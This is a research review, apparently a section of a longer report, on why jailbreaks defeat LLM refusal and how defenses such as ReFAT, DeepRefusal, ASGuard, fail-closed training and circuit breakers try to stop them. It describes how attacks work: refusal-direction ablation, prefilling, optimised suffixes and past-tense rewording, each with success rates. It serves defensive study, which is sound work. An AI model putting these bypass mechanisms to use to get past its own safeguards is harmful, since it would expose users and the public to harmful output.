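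In the four models easiest to jailbreak, the average success rate after subtraction was between 0.1% and 4.5%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate between 57% and 71%, so disturbing the model explains only part of the effect. The vector from the nonsense text stopped every jailbreak the team tried it on, including those in ordinary English. A few vectors transferred less well, such as the one from encyclopedia articles, which left 13% of the jailbreaks working in Vicuna 13B.

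The three Llama models resisted most of the attacks, so the team could test only two or three types on each, with 37 to 50 examples per model. The average attack success rate fell to 0% in Llama 2 13B and 2.5% in Llama 3 8B, but only to 14% in Llama 3.2 3B.

Subtracting the vectors also made the models less capable. Qwen had the best result of the four easily jailbroken models but lost up to 16 percentage points on MMLU, compared with at most 5 for any of the other six models. Ball's team chose one layer and one strength for each model without much tuning, so more careful tuning might reduce these losses.

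The researchers then tested whether the jailbreaks shared the effect that Arditi's work would predict. They calculated a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless requests, much as Arditi's team had calculated the refusal direction, and removed it from each jailbreak vector. In most models, the reduced vectors were much less effective at stopping jailbreaks. In Vicuna 13B, for example, 48% of the jailbreaks still succeeded, up from 2% with the full vectors. Hiding the harmfulness of a request is therefore a large part of what these jailbreaks share.

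Hiding harmfulness from the model doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks work, though. The reduced vectors still did better than random ones, and in MPT 7B they worked almost as well as the full vectors, with 6.6% of jailbreaks surviving instead of 4.5%. The types of jailbreak that hid harmfulness most also weren't the most successful. Requests for poems were among the best at hiding it but worked only about a third of the time on Vicuna 13B. A defense that protected only the model's perception of harm would probably stop many of these attacks in most of the models, but do little for MPT.

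### Less refusal or more affirmation

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied individual attention heads in five Llama and Vicuna models under seven attack strategies. It measured how strongly each head pushed the model towards a word of refusal, such as "Sorry", or a word of agreement, such as "Sure". In Llama-2-7B, one head stood out for refusal and another for agreement.

The table shows the activity of these two heads, scaled so that 1 is the refusal head's normal level for a harmful request and the affirmation head's normal level for a safe one.

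| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request, no attack | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix (GCG) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rewriting by a second model (PAIR) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Evolved prompt (AutoDAN) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Evolved prompt (GPTFuzz) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Rule-based rewriting (ReNeLLM) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Rule-based rewriting (CodeChameleon) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
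| Demonstration-based prompt (DeepInception) | 1.00 | 0.10 |

He and colleagues conclude that all seven strategies suppress refusal and amplify affirmation, though to different degrees. In Llama-2-7B, that description clearly fits only ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception. GCG and PAIR greatly increased affirmation but left the refusal head at full strength. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz reduced refusal but barely changed affirmation.

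A model could switch from refusing to complying because refusal gets weaker or because affirmation gets stronger, just as a change in either of two conductances could make the rat neurons overactive. Protecting the refusal head in Llama-2-7B would do little against GCG or PAIR, although other heads also contribute to refusal and might behave differently.

These different changes may still have a common result. The team trained a classifier to tell harmful requests from safe ones by their activations, then ran it on the jailbreak prompts. The more an attack shifted the two heads towards affirmation, the safer the classifier rated its prompts, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79 in the five models. The shift in the heads therefore accounts for roughly half of the variation in the ratings (41% to 62%), though a correlation can't establish which change caused the other.

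In one AutoDAN example, the model began with a refusal while its refusal head was active, then complied after that activity faded. A defense that protects only the first few words of an answer would not prevent this later compliance.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

The most direct defense would hold the refusal direction in place while the model runs, as Yu's team did in their experiment. But someone with the weights could simply remove that protection. Yu and colleagues instead changed the model by training it to refuse when the direction is missing. They call the method ReFAT, for refusal feature adversarial training, and it works as follows:

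1. Run the current model on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests and calculate the refusal direction at each layer.
2. Give the model harmful requests, removing the direction from its activations part of the time, and train it to refuse in either case.
3. Give it harmless requests with nothing removed and train it to answer them.
4. Calculate the direction again after every four training steps, because training changes it.

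If p is the probability of removing the direction, the training minimises

loss = p × (loss on refusing without the direction) + (1 − p) × (loss on refusing normally) + (loss on answering harmless requests)

After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed. The training data contained 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones, and 150 that only looked dangerous. It included no jailbreak prompts, so the first four attacks in the table below were new to the model. Each cell gives the attack success rates for the original model, the model after ordinary refusal training on the same data, and the model after ReFAT, in that order.

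| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 27.1 / 28.3 / 13.3 | 63.5 / 57.5 / 16.6 | 61.4 / 54.7 / 11.6 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 29.9 / 29.1 / 11.5 | 69.7 / 43.4 / 21.8 | 38.4 / 29.5 / 8.8 |
| Evolved prompt | 2.1 / 1.5 / 0.9 | 77.4 / 50.1 / 28.5 | 13.0 / 11.8 / 6.5 |
| Handwritten template | 7.1 / 7.2 / 5.5 | 72.9 / 15.3 / 6.5 | 26.2 / 9.9 / 9.9 |
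| Removing the refusal direction | 53.3 / 50.8 / 10.4 | 85.6 / 70.0 / 21.1 | 92.8 / 44.2 / 18.8 |

The difference between the second and third figures is the added effect of removing the direction. It was large for optimised suffixes in all three models and zero for handwritten templates in Gemma. ReFAT had little effect on how often the models answered harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Mistral's rate fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, and the other two models' rates hardly changed.

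Training that did not use the refusal direction sometimes worked just as well. One such method finds the most damaging change to the activations and trains the model to withstand it. On Llama-3-8B, it reduced the success rate of optimised suffixes to 9.1%, compared with 13.3% for ReFAT. ReFAT's clearest advantages were that it better withstood removal of the refusal direction and used less compute. It needs about 1.5 forward passes per training step, while the other method needs 11 forward and 11 backward passes.

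Some optimised suffixes still got through, often by making the model switch to Italian or an unfamiliar style of casual English. Yu's team had calculated the direction from ordinary English requests and suggested using more varied requests in future.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. They calculated the refusal direction before training and kept it fixed. During training, they selected each layer with probability 0.5, then removed the direction from each token in the selected layers with probability 0.5. This removed it from about a quarter of all layer and token combinations, so the model had to refuse with the direction missing from unpredictable places.

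DeepRefusal also gives the model the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and trains it to refuse instead of continuing. This prepares it for prefilling, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The table gives attack success rates before and after DeepRefusal. Training did not include the first three attacks listed.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
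|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten template | 7.0 → 0.0 | 7.6 → 0.0 | 82.8 → 1.5 | 10.6 → 0.0 |
| Request posed as a coding task | 87.1 → 0.2 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 89.6 → 0.0 |
| Optimised suffix | 24.0 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 6.0 | 82.0 → 8.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 |
| Removing the refusal direction | 92.5 → 0.2 | 90.4 → 36.9 | not reported | 78.9 → 0.0 |

Most of these results are excellent, and they are the best evidence for protecting a shared mechanism, but there are two exceptions. Mistral remained vulnerable to requests posed as coding tasks, though it resisted the other new attacks. Llama 2 still complied with more than a third of harmful requests when the researchers removed its refusal direction, the change that its training had simulated.

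The team also varied how often they removed the direction from Llama 3. When they never removed it, optimised suffixes succeeded 50% of the time and the model refused 20% of harmless requests. At the probability they chose, those figures were 2% and 28.5%. When they removed it everywhere, no suffix worked, but the model refused 49.5% of harmless requests. Removing the direction clearly caused the improvement, but beyond a certain point, removing it more often only made the model less useful.

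DeepRefusal had no obvious trouble with other languages. The team tested it on translated harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, with 440 each in Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. The four trained models complied with at most 6% of the requests in any of these languages. These plain translations were an easier test than the suffixes that defeated ReFAT.

### Repairing the heads behind one attack

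ReFAT and DeepRefusal try to cover many attacks at once. *ASGuard* (Park, Park and Kang, 2025) instead repairs the specific components that one attack, the tense jailbreak, exploits. A model vulnerable to this attack refuses a request in the present tense but complies with the same request in the past tense.

The researchers first compared requests where changing the tense got past the model's refusal with requests the model refused in both tenses. They traced which connections between the model's components affected its answer, then picked out the attention heads that appeared in those connections only when the jailbreak succeeded. Switching off these heads lowered the jailbreak's success rate by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 1 or 2 for random heads. The heads therefore contributed to the jailbreak but were far from its only cause.

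A head's output is a list of numbers. Park's team learned a separate multiplier for each number, choosing the values that made the model most likely to refuse:

h′ᵢ = sᵢ × hᵢ

For example, the multipliers (0.5, 1, 0) would turn the output (2, −1, 4) into (1, −1, 0). This reduces the parts of the output that help the jailbreak and keeps the rest. The team then froze the multipliers, trained the whole model to refuse with them in place, and removed them afterward. This was meant to teach the model to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads.

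| Model | Success of the tense jailbreak (%) | Refusal of difficult harmless requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 → 8 | 28.9 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 → 8 | 12.9 → 70.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 → 19 | 70.5 → 88.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28 → 9 | 43.5 → 69.2 |

The repair worked and barely changed MMLU scores, but over-refusal rose steeply in every model. The over-refusal test uses harmless requests that are deliberately hard to tell from harmful ones, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. On Qwen, plain fine-tuning stopped the tense jailbreak completely but raised over-refusal even more, to 98.5% of these requests.

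Park and colleagues tried two other attacks on the repaired Llama model. Optimised suffixes succeeded 1% of the time, down from 15% for the original model, and an attack that restates requests in formal logic succeeded 15% of the time, down from 30%. All three attacks may share a mechanism, which would explain these drops. But the repaired model also refused two thirds of the difficult harmless requests, which suggests it had become more cautious about everything, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

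The researchers traced the jailbreaks that still worked on the repaired Llama model and found that only one of the eleven original heads still played a distinctive part. Two other heads had taken on that role. This is a small example of the compensation that the pain researchers feared.

### A shared symptom or a shared cause

The main objection to this approach is that attacks may have the same effect inside a model without having the same cause. Researchers find the refusal direction by comparing requests that models refuse with requests that they answer, so activity along it is likely to fall in any successful jailbreak, whatever mechanism the attack used.

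Yu's experiment with resetting the refusal direction only partly answers this. Arditi's team showed that adding the direction can make a model refuse even a question about yoga. Resetting it might therefore stop an attack even if the attack worked mainly by strengthening affirmation and weakened the refusal direction only as a side effect.

Supporters can reply that a defender doesn't need to know the original cause. A strong enough refusal signal might work whatever else an attack had changed, as extra potassium conductance did in the injured neurons. This is a good argument for defenses that hold the signal in place, but a weaker one for ReFAT and DeepRefusal, which don't stop attackers from suppressing the refusal direction and instead rely on what the model has learned to use in its place.

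Xie and Zhang's team tested this directly with a version of DeepRefusal that kept the removal of the refusal direction but left out the practice with harmful opening words. Attacks that removed the direction from the resulting Llama 3 model succeeded 0% of the time, but optimised suffixes succeeded 50% of the time and prefilling 83.7%. Making refusal independent of one direction left at least two other attacks working, and the developers needed a separate kind of training to stop them.

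A model could also become robust to losing one refusal direction but remain vulnerable through another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues attacked Llama 3 using directions they calculated in five ways, two of them designed to find several separate refusal directions in the same model. These attacks succeeded between 47% and 93% of the time on the original model and at most 1.3% of the time after DeepRefusal. That is reassuring for Llama 3, but they didn't repeat the test on Llama 2, where even the original direction remained a weakness.

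The choice of direction also matters more than the theory suggests. Xie and Zhang's team followed ReFAT's approach and recalculated the direction during training, but removing it from the trained Llama 3 model still produced harmful answers 75.8% of the time. Yu's team had reported 10.4% for the same model family. The teams used different data and training settings, so this isn't an exact replication, but a defense this sensitive to details would be hard to rely on without testing each model.

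A mechanism may not do the same job in different models. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, identified the attention heads that helped two models resist a particular jailbreak, then changed the heads' strength while asking the models to judge whether requests were harmful. In Llama-2-7B, switching the heads off reduced the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching them off made no difference, but amplifying them fivefold reduced recognition from 97.1% to 44.6%. Deng and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly recognise harm in Llama and mainly carry out refusal in Qwen. A developer who copied a repair from one model to the other might protect the wrong step.

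In the open models that researchers have tested, most with fewer than 15 billion parameters, many different prompt attacks weaken the same refusal direction, and training a model to refuse without it often stops attacks that weren't used in training. These results don't establish a universal mechanism, but they make the refusal direction a good place to begin a defense. ReFAT and DeepRefusal train the model to refuse by other means when the direction fails, rather than protecting the direction itself. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* goes further and treats reliance on any single direction as the flaw to fix.

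## The case for building several independent refusal mechanisms

DeepRefusal combined two kinds of training, and a new attack may require a third. Some researchers conclude that developers can't prevent every failure in advance, so they should build models that keep refusing when any one mechanism fails. An attacker would then have to disable all the mechanisms with a single prompt, which should be much harder than disabling one.

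*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) makes the most detailed case for building several independent refusal mechanisms. It argues that refusal in current models is fail-open, like a lock that releases the door when the power goes out, and should be fail-closed, like a lock that keeps the door shut.

### Spare directions that don't take over

Coalson and Hong tested six kinds of prompt attack: optimised suffixes, evolved prompts, prompts rewritten by a second model, handwritten templates, persuasive rewordings and scrambled word order. All six weakened the same refusal direction, by up to 83%. The models had other directions connected with refusal, but these didn't make up for the loss. Ablating a single direction in four undefended models led them to comply with 44% to 93% of harmful requests.

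A further experiment on a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters shows how much refusal can depend on one direction. Although the model had extra refusal training, scrambled requests still worked 82% of the time and cut activity along its refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity reduced their success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same size instead left it at 80%.

### Removing every direction found so far

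Coalson and Hong's training method forces a model to learn new ways of refusing. It repeats these steps up to ten times:

1. Find a direction that currently controls refusal, using an optimisation method instead of the difference between two averages.
2. Remove from the model's activations everything that lies along this direction or any direction found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests in this state, and to answer harmless requests with nothing removed.

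ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove only one direction, so the model can learn to rely on another single direction instead. Here the model can't go back to any direction it has already used. The removal is a projection:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is an activation, and Q is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far. Removing the directions one after another wouldn't work if they weren't perpendicular. Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 3, 2). Removing the first leaves (0, 3, 2). Removing the second then gives (−1.5, 1.5, 2), which has a component along the first direction again. The columns of Q would be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the projection gives (0, 0, 2), with nothing left along either direction.

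Training minimises the sum of two losses:

loss = (loss on refusing harmful requests with the directions removed) + λ × (change in the answers to harmless requests)

The second term compares the original and trained models' probabilities for each next token. The researchers set its weight, λ, to 1. After training, the model runs normally with nothing removed.

### What the method achieved

The researchers trained five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and compared their method with four others. One trains a model to recover after a harmful opening, two train it against computer-optimised disturbances (to its input vectors or its activations), and the fourth is DeepRefusal. These are averages over the five models:

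| Training | Attack success (%) | Compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous (%) | Compliance with ordinary requests (%) | Conversation quality (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 92.4 | 98.4 | 6.6 |
| Recovery from harmful openings | 11.1 | 58.8 | 96.8 | 4.9 |
| Disturbed input vectors | 4.5 | 46.4 | 94.7 | 5.6 |
| Disturbed activations | 2.1 | 61.2 | 94.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 59.6 | 94.2 | 5.8 |
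| Fail-closed | 1.6 | 79.6 | 97.5 | 6.3 |

Fail-closed training reduced attack success by between 90.3% and 97.3%, depending on the model. It outperformed training with disturbed activations by only 0.44 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Its clearer advantage was less over-refusal. Averaged over the two kinds of harmless request, the fail-closed models complied 88.5% of the time, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other methods. The undefended models complied 95.4% of the time, so fail-closed training still increased refusals of harmless requests, mostly those that merely look dangerous. Llama 2 answered only 46% of those, down from 72%. The test used just 50 such requests, and the training data included others from the same collection, so over-refusal could be worse on unfamiliar ones.

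These figures account for attackers who adapt, because the researchers optimised the suffixes, evolved prompts and rewritten prompts directly against each defended model. The rewritten prompts were the hardest for the other methods to block, and each of those methods let at least 17.5% through on its worst model. The worst result for fail-closed training was 4%.

Coalson and Hong then varied the method on the smaller Gemma 2 model and tested it against the four strongest attacks. Average attack success fell steadily from 54.8% to 1.2% over the first seven rounds, and further rounds helped little. With λ at 0, the model complied with only 40.8% of harmless requests. With λ at 2, it complied with 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Removing just the newest direction in each round, instead of all of them, made attacks about five times as successful.

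The result also held on a newer model, Granite 4.1, where average attack success fell from 46% to 1.9%. DeepRefusal did slightly better, at 0.7%, but its model answered only 38% of the harmless requests that look dangerous, while the fail-closed version answered all of them.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose a model has three refusal mechanisms, each of which fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, all three fail together against

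0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of attacks. Now suppose the mechanisms share a weakness, so that 5% of attacks disable all three at once. This common cause accounts for 5 of the 10 percentage points. To make up the rest, each mechanism must fail independently against about 5.3% of the other attacks. The chance that all three fail is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%, which is fifty times as high. A developer who tested each mechanism alone would see no difference, because each would still fail 10% of the time.

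For n mechanisms, the formula is

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

where c is the share of attacks that disable everything and q is each mechanism's failure rate against the others. Adding mechanisms shrinks only the second term. Ten mechanisms with the same 5% common cause would still fail together 5% of the time. Three mechanisms whose common cause accounted for only 1 of their 10 points would fail together about 1.1% of the time. Once a model has a few mechanisms, removing a weakness they share is worth far more than adding another.

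A common cause of failure is more serious than these percentages suggest, because attackers don't choose attacks at random. Someone who finds an attack that disables every mechanism can use it every time.

### Whether the new mechanisms are independent

Coalson and Hong studied the ten directions that their method found in Llama 3 8B. They added each one to the model's activations on harmless requests. Five of the directions cut compliance below 80%, and three of these cut it below 10%, so several directions can each cause refusal alone. When Coalson and Hong ablated the directions cumulatively, the model still complied with only 1% of harmful requests after all ten were gone. A version whose training had removed only the newest direction each time had also learned several refusal directions, but its compliance rose to 97% when they were ablated.

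This comparison is good evidence for removing the whole span during training, but it is a fairly easy test of the finished model, which had already been trained to refuse without those directions. It also doesn't show what produces the remaining refusals. The last five directions were barely active on harmful requests, and Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds trained the model to refuse in nonlinear ways that a search for directions can't find.

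A harder test is to calculate a new direction from the defended model and ablate it. Ablating the difference-in-means direction had no effect on the fail-closed Llama 3 model, but ablating a direction found by optimisation made it comply with 17% of harmful requests. On the three other models tested, neither kind of direction raised compliance above 1.5%. DeepRefusal's version of Llama 3 complied 16% of the time under the difference-in-means ablation and 37.5% under the optimised one, although its developers had reported 0.2%.

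The prompt attacks cast doubt on the directions' independence. They weakened all five of Llama 3's active directions at once, by between 10% and 58%. The similarity between these directions and the model's activations was normally 0.07 to 0.08 on harmful requests and at most 0.03 on harmless ones, so a 58% reduction brings a direction down to roughly its level for a harmless request. Evolved and rewritten prompts weakened the first two directions by about this much, but the other three by only 25% to 45%. These attacks rarely worked, so enough activity apparently remained for the model to refuse. But directions that weaken together aren't independent in the sense the arithmetic requires, and a stronger attack of the same kind might suppress all five.

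Coalson and Hong call their mechanisms redundant, but a defender needs them to be degenerate, so that they fail under different conditions. Although the ten directions differ geometrically, the model learned them all from the same kind of data, by the same method and for the same purpose.

Attacks unlike the main six better show whether the mechanisms share a weakness. The average success rate of prefilling attacks across the five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models had rates of at most 5.5%, but Llama 3 still complied between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time, although it had resisted the six main attacks better than any other model. All its mechanisms may act mainly when it begins an answer, so an attacker who writes the opening would bypass them all. Coalson and Hong accept that some models may need specific training against prefilling.

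Attackers also did better when they could try 7,200 random variations of each request. They succeeded 14% of the time against the fail-closed Llama 2 model and 12% against the smaller Gemma model, though these rates are still far below the 98% and 82% for the undefended versions. Among the original six attacks, scrambling the word order worked 21.5% of the time on the larger Gemma model, while none of the other five exceeded 3%.

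The researchers acknowledge several limits. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful and may have made mistakes. They tested no models trained to reason before answering, which might refuse in a different, nonlinear way. They also cannot fully explain why the method works.

### Many neurons and one direction

Other teams have tried to spread refusal across neurons, the individual units inside a model's MLP layers. Attackers with the weights can find the neurons that matter most to refusal and switch them off. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, trained models to refuse without them. They gave each neuron a score:

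score = max(0, −a × g)

Here a is the neuron's activation, and g is the rate at which the loss on refusing changes as the activation rises. The score estimates how much harder refusal would become with the neuron switched off. For example, an activation of 2 and a rate of −0.3 give a score of 0.6. The team averaged the scores over many requests, then kept the 8,000 top-scoring neurons switched off throughout training, along with a random 15% of the others at each step. They then switched all the neurons back on and attacked the finished models. The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests the models answered before and after this training.

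| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off important neurons | 279 → 9 | 176 → 7 |
| Ablating the refusal direction | 299 → 289 | 133 → 17 |

Qwen became highly resistant to losing neurons but remained almost as easy to jailbreak through its refusal direction as before. Many neurons can add to the same direction in the residual stream, so removing that direction blocks all their contributions to it at once. Llama improved on both tests, so spreading refusal across neurons can also reduce this shared weakness, but a developer can't assume it will without testing.

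Simpler training also produces much of the gain on Qwen. Plain fine-tuning on the same data, or using only one of the two kinds of switching off, cut harmful answers from 279 to between 21 and 38.

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) updates the list of important neurons as training proceeds. Every 200 steps, it picks out the 5% of neurons in each layer that best distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and trains the model to refuse with those switched off. On Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of an attack on safety neurons from 89% to 4%. Choosing the neurons only once, by an earlier method, left the rate at 29%, presumably because refusal had moved to neurons not on the list. The defense also held up against attackers who knew how it worked and kept removing newly important neurons. However, none of the six attacks in the main tests ablated a refusal direction,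 so the training might leave the same weakness that Qwen had.

Gao and colleagues also prove that their method lowers an upper bound on attack success, but the proof assumes that an attacker's chances against each neuron are independent. It gives the probability of exploiting at least one of s neurons as

P = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

where α is the chance of exploiting any one of them. With three neurons and α = 0.1, this is 27.1%. The formula describes a fail-open system, in which a single failure is enough and every extra neuron gives the attacker another chance. If refusal survived until all three failed, the probability would be 0.1%. The proof therefore can't show how much protection a model gains from having several mechanisms.

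### A possible common cause in the training data

Refusals may share a weakness because the examples used to train them often begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition pushes a model's activations in much the same direction for every harmful request, which makes refusal easy to remove by ablating that direction.

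Labunets measures the effect with stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of activation changes occupies. For a matrix M, it is the sum of the squared singular values (the matrix's strengths along its main directions) divided by the largest one:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates. Three equal strengths give 3. If the matrix records only the first token of each refusal, the formula reduces to 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common first token. The result is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 first tokens.

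To test whether variety helps, Labunets trained copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different opening tokens. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies with more varied openings had activations of higher stable rank, and ablating a single direction reduced their refusals less. Varying the openings takes little effort and weakens a possible common cause, but the evidence comes from one small model. Labunets didn't test ablation of several directions and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense.

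Refusal can also extend beyond the opening of an answer. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites a method that spreads refusal across many of the answer's tokens. Ablation reduced refusal by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models.

### Changes to the weights

Ablating directions and switching off neurons both test how well a model resists attackers who have its weights. Coalson and Hong found that their trained models withstood the loss of safety neurons much better than the undefended originals did. In three of the four undefended models, attackers could reach a success rate of at least 85% while reducing accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 8%. Reaching that rate in the trained models reduced accuracy by about 19%. Attackers could still make the trained models comply, but the models would then be less capable and so less useful to them.

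Coalson and Hong did not test further training on harmful examples, the most obvious way to change an open model. Such training can adjust all the weights at once, and it favours whatever changes make compliance more likely. It could therefore weaken every refusal mechanism together, even if removing any one of them leaves the others working. Only an experiment could show how long several mechanisms would last under such training. TamperBench's results give little reason for optimism, since attackers could make even the five specially hardened models in that study comply.

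Attackers can also repeat their analysis after a developer changes the model. *Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a defense that adds a decoy signal, so that anyone who calculates the refusal direction finds and removes the wrong one. Attackers who adapted their calculation to the decoy raised their success rate back to 65%. Someone with the weights of a fail-closed model could keep searching for new directions after the first ablation failed. Coalson and Hong ablated newly calculated directions only one at a time, so they didn't measure how well such a search would work.

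The case for several mechanisms is strongest when a developer keeps the weights private, because an attacker who can only send prompts has to get past every mechanism at once and can't inspect or retrain any of them.

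## The case for acting on what the model produces

Supporters of outcome-level defenses think the best place for a developer to try to stop an attack is the model's output. An attacker may use role-play, an encoded request, an optimised suffix or edited weights, and may even disable every refusal mechanism, but still needs the model to write the harmful answer. A defense that responds to harmful content doesn't need to know how the model came to produce it, just as some drugs calm overactive neurons whatever made them overactive.

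Outputs may also be easier to cover than attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) argues that a developer can't identify every input that might lead to harmful text but can define the kinds of text to prevent. A long answer also gives the defense many chances to react. The model writes one token at a time, so the attacker has to avoid triggering the defense at any step until the useful part is complete.

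Attackers can respond by disguising the answer, but this tends to make the model less useful to them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by testing Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, but it got 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Cunningham's team warn that the gap between these two scores suggests attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

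Developers have tried disrupting the internal states that accompany harmful text, filtering the text itself, and rewarding safe answers during training. In practice, most of these defenses also depend on the wording of the request or on what happens inside the model, so how the model comes to produce harmful text matters more than the argument for targeting outputs suggests.

### Circuit breakers

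Refusal training leaves a model able to write harmful text once an attack has got past refusal. Zou's team tried to remove that ability with a method they call circuit breaking. It changes the activations that accompany harmful output, so that a model that starts on a harmful answer breaks down into nonsense or turns to a refusal. The training works as follows:

1. Collect one set of harmful answers and another of text that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations.
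2. Run the original model and a copy of it on the same text, and record the activations of both at chosen layers.
3. On harmful text, train the copy until its activations no longer resemble the original's. On acceptable text, train it to keep them the same.

Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, so the researchers deleted the requests from the harmful training examples and kept only the answers. This let them train the model in the state it would be in after refusal had failed. They also added correct refusals to the acceptable text so that the model would still refuse when it should.

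Training minimises

loss = a × max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b × ‖k − k′‖

Here h and h′ are the activations of the original model and the copy on harmful text, and k and k′ are their activations on acceptable text. The cosine is h·h′ divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when the activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The second term is the distance between k and k′. During training, the weight a falls by half and b rises from zero to the same final value.

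For example, if the original activation is (3, 4), a copy that still produces (3, 4) has a cosine of 1. A copy that produces (5, 0) has a cosine of 0.6, and one that produces (4, −3) has a cosine of 0. Moving further, to (−3, −4), has no added benefit because the formula counts its cosine of −1 as 0.

The table shows attack success rates in percent. The adversarially trained model is an existing version of Mistral that its developers trained to resist optimised suffixes.

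| Attack | Mistral-7B: original | Mistral-7B: adversarial training | Mistral-7B: circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B: original | Llama-3-8B: circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Optimised suffix | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Altering directions linked to refusal | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
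| Average of all ten tests | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Adversarial training did slightly better than circuit breakers against optimised suffixes, the attack it was trained on, but left Mistral vulnerable to rewritten prompts. Circuit breakers gave more even protection without training on any of these attacks. Their advantage is clearest against prefilling, where a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers complied with 3.3% of requests and one of the same size with fail-closed training complied with more than 80%. The two teams' tests weren't identical, but a difference this large makes sense if prefilling bypasses refusal at the start of an answer and circuit breakers act on the rest of it.

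The models' conversation scores hardly changed, but over-refusal on a set of real users' conversations rose from 2% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Circuit breakers also worked on actions, cutting a Llama model's compliance with harmful requests by more than 80% when the researchers forced it to begin its reply by using a software tool. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) later found that a stronger attack could succeed every time, so the original results may overstate how robust these models are.

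Circuit breakers act on outcomes only indirectly, by changing the model's activations. Zou's team argue that the internal representation behind a harmful output is the same whatever attack elicited it. If a model could instead produce the same harmful text from several internal states, training might disrupt some and leave others intact. Degeneracy would then be as much of a problem for circuit breakers as for refusal training.

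The protection also depends on the training examples. Zou's team divided their harmful text into six categories and trained a separate model on each. Every model resisted attacks well in its own category, but protection in other categories depended on how similar the harms were. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Developers who use circuit breakers therefore still have to anticipate the kinds of harm they want to prevent, even if they may not have to predict the attacks.

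The team also tried monitoring the activations without changing them. A small classifier read the activations for each token of the answer and stopped the model if it detected harm. Over five tests, this cut average attack success from 80.6% to 14.3% on Mistral and from 32.6% to 6.8% on Llama. Circuit breakers did somewhat better, at 11.2% and 3.1%. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the classifier, so attackers who did might get past it more often.

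### Filtering the answer as the model writes it

A filter on the text itself can work without any access to activations. The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a pair of filters, one for requests and one for answers. Each is a language model that the team trained to recognise harmful content, in these steps:

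1. Write a constitution, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. Have a model without safety training write requests and answers of every kind on the list.
3. Vary these examples by translating them, rephrasing them or putting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks.
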